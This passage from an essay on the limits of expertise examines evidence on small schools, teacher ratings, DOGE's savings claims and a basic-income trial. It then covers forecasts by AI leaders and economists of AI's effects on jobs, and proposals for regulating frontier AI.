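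One argument for small schools was that they appear surprisingly often among the best. The statistician Howard Wainer and his colleague Harris Zwerling checked this using fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, reports that the smallest 3% of schools took six of the top 50 places, or 12%, but also nine of the bottom 50.

This happens because an average based on fewer pupils varies more. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average score of n pupils has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose a state has 1,000 equally good schools and σ is 100 points. The schools' averages then differ only because of which pupils happen to be at each school that year.

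| Invented schools, all equally good | Number of schools | Pupils tested in each | Standard deviation of the average | Schools 30 or more points above the mean | Schools 30 or more points below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 25 | 20 points | 7 | 7 |
| Large | 900 | 100 | 10 points | 1 | 1 |

A donor who visited the eight best schools would find that seven were small, and might conclude that large schools should be broken up. Seven of the eight worst schools would also be small, but donors looking for a model to copy have little reason to visit them.

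Researchers knew about this problem while the foundation was still making grants. Gelman (2005) posted a comment from the economist Alex Tabarrok that explained it and cited a 2002 paper by the economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger. Gelman added that most of his statistics students get a similar example about cancer rates wrong every year, so the mistake isn't limited to software entrepreneurs.

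Splitting up a school can also do harm. Wainer describes Mountlake Terrace High School, near Seattle, which used a Gates grant to divide its 1,800 students among five small schools. Students complained that there was just one English teacher and one maths teacher, and that teachers had to teach subjects they didn't really know. Among Pennsylvania's eleventh-graders, larger schools did better on average.

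Wainer says the programme was based on ignorance of this equation. That is too harsh, because he examined only one of many arguments for small schools. Supporters also hoped that teachers in a small school would know their pupils better, and a ranking of test scores can't refute that.

Later evidence was much more favourable to small schools. Many of New York City's new small high schools had more applicants than places and filled them partly by lottery, which allowed researchers to make a fair comparison. Education Week's *Small Schools* (2016) cites a study by the research organisation MDRC that found graduation rates 9.5 percentage points higher. Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* describes another lottery study, covering 108 programmes, that found gains in achievement. Greene's *Bring Back Tom Vander Ark* (2013) quotes a study in Chicago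 that found students at small schools were more likely to graduate but had no better test scores.

These schools were mostly new, with new staff and often a new curriculum, so their size may not fully explain their success. Gates drew a similar distinction in his letter, saying that the foundation had less success changing existing schools than creating new ones. He also said that many of its schools had better attendance and graduation rates but did not prepare enough students for college. The foundation had announced in 2005, years before the lottery studies appeared, that it was moving away from breaking up large schools. It may have adopted small schools partly because of bad evidence, then lost interest in them before better evidence was available.

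### Rating teachers

The foundation turned next to teachers, this time with plenty of expert support. Economists had found that pupils learn much more in a year with some teachers than with others. Thomas Kane, who had co-written the 2002 paper on small samples, led the foundation's research on identifying the better teachers.

From 2009, three school districts and four groups of charter schools rated their teachers on classroom observations and their pupils' progress in tests. They were to use the ratings to decide whom to train, promote, pay more or dismiss. The programme cost about $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million.

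Brian Stecher and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research published their final evaluation, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, in 2018. They compared participating schools with similar schools in the same states that had not joined. After about six years, test scores and graduation rates were not dramatically better, and poor and minority pupils had not gained greater access to effective teachers.

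The schools gave very few teachers a low rating, so the ratings led to few dismissals. Other districts were adopting similar policies at the time, which could have improved the comparison schools too and hidden a benefit. The participating districts were also not chosen by lottery. Still, spending $575 million should have made a noticeable difference. Economists who specialised in education had supplied much of the theory, so they are at least as responsible for the failure as Gates is.

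### The Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk came to government with a record of cutting costs. By his own account, he reduced Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 after buying the company in 2022, and the site kept running. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk told his engineers to delete any part or process they could, and said that if they didn't end up putting at least 10% back, they hadn't deleted enough. This can work well for rocket engines, because engineers can soon find out from a test firing which part was necessary.

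In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team rather than a real department. Musk led it in practice. The government soon emailed federal workers an offer of several months' pay if they agreed to resign. The subject line, "Fork in the Road", was the one Musk had used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff.

| Date | Savings promised or claimed |
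|---|---|
| October 2024 | Musk tells a rally he can cut "at least $2 trillion" |
| January 2025 | Musk calls $2 trillion the best case and sees a good chance of $1 trillion |
| April 2025 | Musk expects $150 billion in the 2026 fiscal year |
| October 2025 | DOGE's website claims $214 billion |

Reporters could confirm only a small part of DOGE's claimed savings. The largest item on its first list was an $8 billion immigration contract that was actually worth $8 million. In August 2025 Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and put the real figure at about $1.4 billion. DOGE had mostly counted each contract's ceiling, the most an agency could spend under it, rather than what the agency would otherwise have spent. In December the *New York Times* checked the 40 largest items then on the list and found only 12 that seemed accurate.

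Federal spending rose from about $6.75 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year to about $7.0 trillion in 2025. It might have risen further without DOGE, so a better comparison is with the projection for 2025 that the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's non-partisan budget agency, made a few days before DOGE began. That projection was also about $7.0 trillion. Because these figures are rounded, DOGE could have saved tens of billions of dollars, but it is unlikely to have saved hundreds of billions unless other costs unexpectedly grew by as much. In February 2026 the office projected spending of about $7.4 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year.

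The federal workforce shrank by about 271,000 people, or 9%, between January and November 2025. Researchers at the Cato Institute, which favours smaller government, called this the largest peacetime cut on record but saw no noticeable effect on spending. Civilian pay and benefits cost roughly $300 billion a year, so employing 9% fewer people saves about $27 billion, or 0.4% of the budget. Some cuts may increase the deficit. The tax agency had lost about a quarter of its staff by May 2025, and laying off auditors loses the government money if they collect more in unpaid tax than they earn.

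DOGE's defenders point out that many cancelled contracts would have run for years, so some savings will come later. They also argue that cautious reformers had been recommending the same improvements for decades without result. For example, DOGE pushed the government to process retirement applications online. The government was still keeping the paper files in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Musk also had reason to suspect a lot of waste, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud.

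Cancelling contracts and dismissing staff is a different job from catching fraud. In the first week of his second term, Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, whose offices investigate fraud. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been "a little bit successful" and that he wouldn't do it again.

Savings figures also leave out what the money was buying. In July 2025, researchers projected in *The Lancet* that cuts to American foreign aid could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Their model extrapolates from the past, and other donors or governments may fill some of the gap, but even a small fraction of those deaths would be an enormous loss of life.

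### Knowledge, law or politics

Some of DOGE's mistakes came from not knowing how the government works. Musk promised to cut $2 trillion, but public budget tables showed that the part of federal spending Congress sets each year, including all of defence, came to about $1.8 trillion. Nearly all the rest was interest and benefits such as Social Security and Medicare, which Trump had promised to protect.

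In February 2025 Musk posted figures from a Social Security database that listed millions of people over 100 as alive, and joked that vampires might be collecting benefits. The agency's inspector general had examined the same problem in 2023 and found that about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no recorded date of death, but roughly 98% of them were receiving no payments. A good software engineer could read the database correctly and still not know whether a missing date of death meant that someone was being paid.

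Sahil Lavingia, who founded the online shop platform Gumroad, joined DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs. He wrote an AI program to flag contracts the department could do without. ProPublica reported that the program read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output. He also said publicly that the government was more efficient than he had expected, and lost his job soon afterwards. He seems to have learned quickly, which is some evidence that able outsiders can, but DOGE gave its recruits little time to learn before they made cuts.

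The law would have constrained a better-informed team too. Under a 1974 act, a president generally can't refuse to spend money that Congress has approved for a purpose unless Congress agrees, so an agency that cancels a contract may have to spend the money on something else. In July 2025 Congress agreed to take back $9 billion, mostly from foreign aid. That month, despite Musk's objection that the bill was a "disgusting abomination", it also passed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

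Law and politics would probably have stopped DOGE from saving anything like $2 trillion, however much its staff knew about government. With more knowledge, Musk would have realised this before he made the promise, and DOGE would have avoided the errors in its list of savings.

Earlier reformers had similar trouble. In 1984 a commission of executives under the businessman J. Peter Grace told President Reagan that its proposals would save $424 billion over three years. Congress's budget and audit offices examined most of the proposals and estimated that these would save $98 billion, compared with the commission's estimate of $298 billion. Congress ignored many of them. President Clinton's reform in the 1990s relied heavily on career civil servants, and Congress approved payments to encourage staff to leave. The federal workforce fell by about 426,000 over eight years, partly because the Cold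 War had ended. But Congress's auditors found that the reformers had claimed credit for savings that had other causes, so insiders can exaggerate savings too.

### A thousand dollars a month

In January 2016 Sam Altman announced that he wanted to fund a study of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. Altman then ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, and had recently helped to found OpenAI. He was "fairly confident" that a national scheme would come eventually, because he expected technology to eliminate many jobs. But he listed things he didn't know, such as whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things.

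Altman contributed about $14 million of the study's roughly $60 million cost, and social scientists designed and ran it. Elizabeth Rhodes directed the research, with the economists Eva Vivalt, Alexander Bartik and Sarah Miller and the political scientist David Broockman. They recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys.

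In July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their own yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower, and their partners also worked less. The largest increase in recipients' use of time was in leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although some people had hoped the money would let them hold out for better ones.

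Incomes in both groups rose a good deal as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so a before-and-after comparison would have been as misleading as it was for job training.

Recipients spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the difference had faded by the second. Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even quite small gains. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear overall increase in the number who did.

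These findings disappointed many supporters of basic income, but they don't settle whether it is a good idea. An opponent might see a 1.3-hour drop in weekly work as a waste of taxpayers' money, while a supporter might be glad that a tired parent could spend that time at home. Recipients kept most of the benefit, since their households' other income fell by only about 21 cents for each dollar they received.

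The trial also couldn't test the national scheme that Altman had in mind. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, more than 40% of federal spending in 2025. The taxes to fund it would affect how much people work, and rents and wages might change if everyone had the extra money. Participants also knew that the payments would stop after three years, so few can have planned their careers as if the money would last for life.

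## AI researchers and executives on jobs and regulation

Sam Altman wanted to study basic income because he expected technology to eliminate many jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Amodei started his career as a biologist and has worked on AI since 2014.

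Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied in April 2026 that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." He was referring to Sam Altman and to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with him. LeCun told people to listen instead to economists who had spent their careers on the subject.

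This is close to Ballantyne's argument against trespassing, and LeCun deserves some credit for including himself. But he soon broke his own rule in a May interview, reported in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He again deferred to economists on labour, then called the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He also predicted that new jobs would replace the lost ones and that AI would increase demand for people with advanced degrees.

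LeCun may only have been passing on what economists had told him, as anyone is free to do, when he said that new technologies have usually taken about fifteen years to deliver their promised productivity gains. But he also said that AI is not "qualitatively different" from earlier technologies, and his forecast depends on that claim. Economists know what happened after electricity spread, but they need to know a good deal about AI to judge whether it is similar enough for that history to be a guide. This makes the question hybridized, meaning that it requires expertise in both fields.

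LeCun's other reason for ignoring chief executives is their vested interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. This objection is not about expertise, since it would apply equally to a labour economist on Anthropic's payroll. It is also hard to apply, because a warning that AI will replace office workers advertises it to employers but may also frighten voters into demanding restrictions. LeCun himself may gain if people think less of today's models, since he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI to overcome what he considers their limits. A speaker's commercial interest is a good reason to check a forecast against other sources, but not to believe the opposite.

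### What economists and AI experts expect

Anyone who takes LeCun's advice needs to know what economists think. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that the economist Ezra Karger and fourteen colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls.

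Respondents estimated which of three descriptions would best fit AI at the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI will be able to do as cheaply and reliably as humans, not how widely people will use it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Review research literature like a capable PhD student; handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
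| Moderate | Handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; do years of research in months or days | 14% |

Respondents then forecast the American economy based on their own view of how AI would develop, and again for each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecasts for around 2050, based on their own view and for the rapid scenario. "AI experts" combines the company staff and the policy researchers. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

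| Group | Yearly growth | Yearly growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists thought AI would probably improve a great deal, but expected economic growth to stay near its current rate of 2.4%. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to slow growth.

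Rapid AI progress made a larger difference to their forecasts. The researchers estimate that AI would cause about half of the forecast fall in labour force participation, or roughly 10 million jobs, with the rest due mostly to ageing. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. These would be big changes, but the country has had growth, participation and inequality at those levels before.

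Economists and AI experts both forecast unemployment below Amodei's range. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected unemployment of only 6% that year. The AI experts expected 8% in 2050. However, people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a much larger loss of jobs could show up as lower workforce participation instead.

Forecasts mostly varied more within groups than between them. If progress is rapid, the groups' median forecasts of growth in the late 2020s ranged from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts alone ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. Knowing that a forecast came from an economist and not an engineer is therefore of little help to a listener, at least over a few years. In forecasts for 2050, the AI experts were clearly more optimistic about growth.

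### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, AI researchers are the people to ask. Karger's team tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how able AI would be.

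That last figure is small because the typical economist thought rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Economists did disagree about how likely the rapid scenario was. A quarter gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But that gap of about 13 points changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. The growth forecasts of two economists who both assume rapid progress can easily differ by ten times as much.

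The result therefore depends on whom the researchers asked. Some technologists think very capable AI could raise growth to around 30% a year. For someone who believes that, the same 13-point difference in probability would change expected growth by nearly 4 percentage points, and the speed of AI progress would matter a great deal. Respondents may also have pictured different machines when they read the same scenario, so some of their disagreement may have been about AI itself. The researchers acknowledge this but think the effect was small.

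The survey has weaknesses too. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and only two of the economists came from a list of especially well-known ones. It also displayed past figures prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* supports LeCun to the extent that economics seems to be the main source of disagreement among the people who answered. But economists' answers vary widely, and they admit they are unsure. Nobody knows yet which group forecasts these effects best. The researchers plan to find out as the results come in, according to their summary of the paper.

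Economists were more united about policy. About 72% supported paying to retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation, while only 14% supported guaranteeing everyone a federal job, compared with 57% of the public. Yet they expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. They must have opposed it for some other reason, such as its cost or their view of what governments should do, a question on which economists have no special authority. They also expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 percentage points, the effect Vivalt and colleagues found in the trial Altman helped to fund.

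### When machines do everything better

According to Semafor, Amodei has written that AI will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". Many people conclude that nobody would then have a job. Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous two centuries ago in his writing on trade between countries.

Suppose a city has 100 AI servers and 600 workers, and needs people or machines to review contracts and teach children to read.

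| In one hour | Contracts reviewed | Lessons given |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 60 | 6 |
| One person | 1 | 1 |

The servers are better at both teaching and reviewing contracts. The city wants 600 lessons an hour. Teaching them would keep all 100 servers busy and leave the 600 people to review 600 contracts. If the people taught instead, the children would get the same number of lessons and the servers could review 6,000 contracts.

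Giving one lesson takes a server as long as reviewing ten contracts, but takes a person only as long as reviewing one. People therefore have what economists call a comparative advantage in teaching, even though a server teaches six times as fast. So "machines do everything better" doesn't by itself imply that people will have no work.

It doesn't imply that the work will pay well, either. A school won't pay a person more for a lesson than it would pay for a server to give the same lesson. If a server gives six lessons an hour and an hour costs $180, each lesson costs $30, so a person can charge up to $30. If companies then build so many servers that an hour costs $6, a person can charge at most $1.

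In this example, wages hold up only while servers are scarce. If companies can keep building them cheaply until there are no contracts left to review, using a server to teach no longer takes it away from other work. How poor this makes the teacher depends on what she buys. Her dollar will still buy a lesson, or anything else that servers make cheap, but her rent depends on land, and her heating bill depends on energy that the servers also use. Her job may disappear if the law sets a minimum wage above $1, or if supervising her costs the school more than $1. She would be much better off if parents would pay extra for a human teacher.

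Some economists have modelled this outcome. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites work by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income. Korinek therefore thinks something like Amodei's fear is possible, and he has the training LeCun asks for.

Amodei takes basic economics into account. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes an essay in which he says people can still contribute "through comparative advantage", at least for now. He has since described AI as a general substitute for human labour, which would mean it could also do the new jobs that displaced workers might move into. He is well placed to judge how soon AI will be that capable and that cheap, but has no such advantage in judging how quickly firms will reorganise or whether customers will want people to serve them. Comparative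 advantage also doesn't determine how fast people can adjust. A paralegal who loses her job can't become a nurse within a month, even if hospitals need nurses.

### Economists on what AI can do

Economists may overreach when they forecast AI, just as AI researchers may when they forecast wages. In the survey, though, economists' average forecast was close to that of AI experts. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61%, and AI experts gave them 62%. The AI experts disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%.

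Both groups may have been too cautious. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 handles half of the programming tasks that take a day, already looked out of date. A separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher chance in February 2026, but the panel's economic forecasts were hardly different.

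Economists probably overreach most often when an economic estimate contains a technical assumption that is easy to miss. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He reasoned partly that most of the tasks AI could affect were worth little or were ones it could not yet do reliably. Even if his economics is sound, the estimate could be far too low, because it relies on a judgement about what the technology could do in 2024.

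Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in October 2026 that if he had to choose between today's AI and twenty staff with doctorates or working towards them, he would regretfully choose the AI. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly. He defends the claim task by task in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). As a junior staffer in the 1990s he mostly wrote short analyses, memos and drafts, and he thinks AI could do 95% of that work. As chair he briefed the president, testified to Congress and argued in meetings, which he thinks AI can't do.

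Furman isn't an AI researcher, but his judgement depends as much on knowing the job as on knowing the software. He thinks seniority and talent have little to do with how hard someone is to replace. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, to be safer than some senior economists at his own, the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend their days running meetings and building coalitions. An engineer who had never worked there might assume instead that the most senior people are the hardest to replace because they are the cleverest. Furman says he isn't sure, and his critics may be right that he underestimates what junior economists contribute.

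### Radiologists, and the figures so far

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers LeCun told people not to listen to, said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, who had never worked as a radiologist, thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

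Hinton's remark made forecasts about both software and hiring, and the one about hiring was further off. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. When scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. A hospital manager could have told Hinton this without knowing anything about neural networks. However, people remember the case because he was wrong, and it is weak evidence of how often AI researchers misjudge jobs or what more capable systems will do to radiology.

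Amodei's forecast could still come true by May 2030, but the earliest date in his range, May 2026, passed without anything like it happening. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026, according to federal figures in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026). That is well below the 9.5% that economists in the survey expected for this age group in 2030. But overall labour force participation fell from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 62% by February 2026, so some people may have stopped looking for work.

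More detailed studies disagree about why hiring of young people fell. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but young people's employment did not fall most at the firms that had adopted AI. Higher interest rates or a change in what customers wanted could produce the same pattern. LaLonde's comparisons had the same problem, and adjusting for recorded differences between occupations may not solve it.

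The two parts of Amodei's forecast are also hard to reconcile. On the survey's narrow definition, white-collar jobs employ about 20% of the American labour force. If half of those jobs were entry-level, which is probably too high, and AI eliminated half of the entry-level ones, 5% of the labour force would lose their jobs. Unemployment would rise from about 4%, its level when he spoke, to about 9%, even if none of those workers found other work. A broader definition of white-collar work would raise that figure, but unemployment of 20% would also require large job losses among other workers. Somebody who worked with employment figures every day would probably have noticed this.

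### Who should write the rules

In November 2026 Amodei recommended five principles for a law on the most advanced AI models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Each principle depends on some questions that AI researchers are well placed to answer and some that they are not.

| Proposal | Questions about the technology | Questions about institutions |
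|---|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Which tests reveal a danger early enough? | Will companies report incidents that could cost them customers? |
| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block dangerous ones | How reliable are the tests? | Can an agency hire good testers, resist political pressure and defend its decisions in court? |
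| Outside evaluators work inside companies with roughly the access of employees | What do they need to see? | Who chooses and pays them, and will they come to side with the company? |
| A much stronger model can't help to build the next one until a waiting period ends | How fast can AI improve AI, and what can people check in that time? | How can a law define "much stronger" so that companies can't evade it with a series of smaller steps? |
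| The law moderates the whole industry's rate of progress | How can anyone measure the rate? | Will rival companies obey, and what will China do? |

Amodei has better grounds for confidence about the middle column than almost anyone in Congress, but specialists disagree with each other there too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who called talk of self-improving AI a "hype train". Other critics think Amodei isn't worried enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His estimate of the time needed is mainly technical, but whether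 China would sign and keep such an agreement is a question for people who study diplomacy.

Two professors of public policy also disagreed when Stanton asked them whether Congress would pass a law. Steven Cohen expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation and thought a bipartisan bill unlikely, while Shobita Parthasarathy thought Republicans might be ready to cooperate on safety.

Critics also accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, or turning regulation to their own advantage. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs to stay in a small group of dominant companies. A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up with thirty employees may not be able to afford them. President Trump's adviser David Sacks has gone further and called the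 alarm about AI a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks has spent much of his career as a technology investor, so he isn't disinterested about regulation either.

A company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold would do little to keep start-ups out of the market, but it would let Anthropic release nearly everything it makes.

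Amodei's main reply is that voluntary caution can't work, because a single careless company is enough to put the public at risk. He also points out that Anthropic, without any law requiring it, delayed training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve later ones. These steps are some evidence that he is sincere, but they may not have cost much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the news.

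Both the charge of capture and the reply to it are mostly about motives. A company that makes fire doors profits if the law requires them, but the doors still slow the spread of fire. Congress has to judge the proposals on their merits, which requires what Cohen calls "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Independent experts are hard to find because the companies can pay them far more than a government agency can.

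According to The Decoder, Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation because it inspects aircraft designs before anyone can sell them. But the agency has too few specialists of its own and for years has let manufacturers' employees do much of the inspection on its behalf. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's engineers knew more about the plane than the regulator did, but they worked for a company that wanted it approved quickly.
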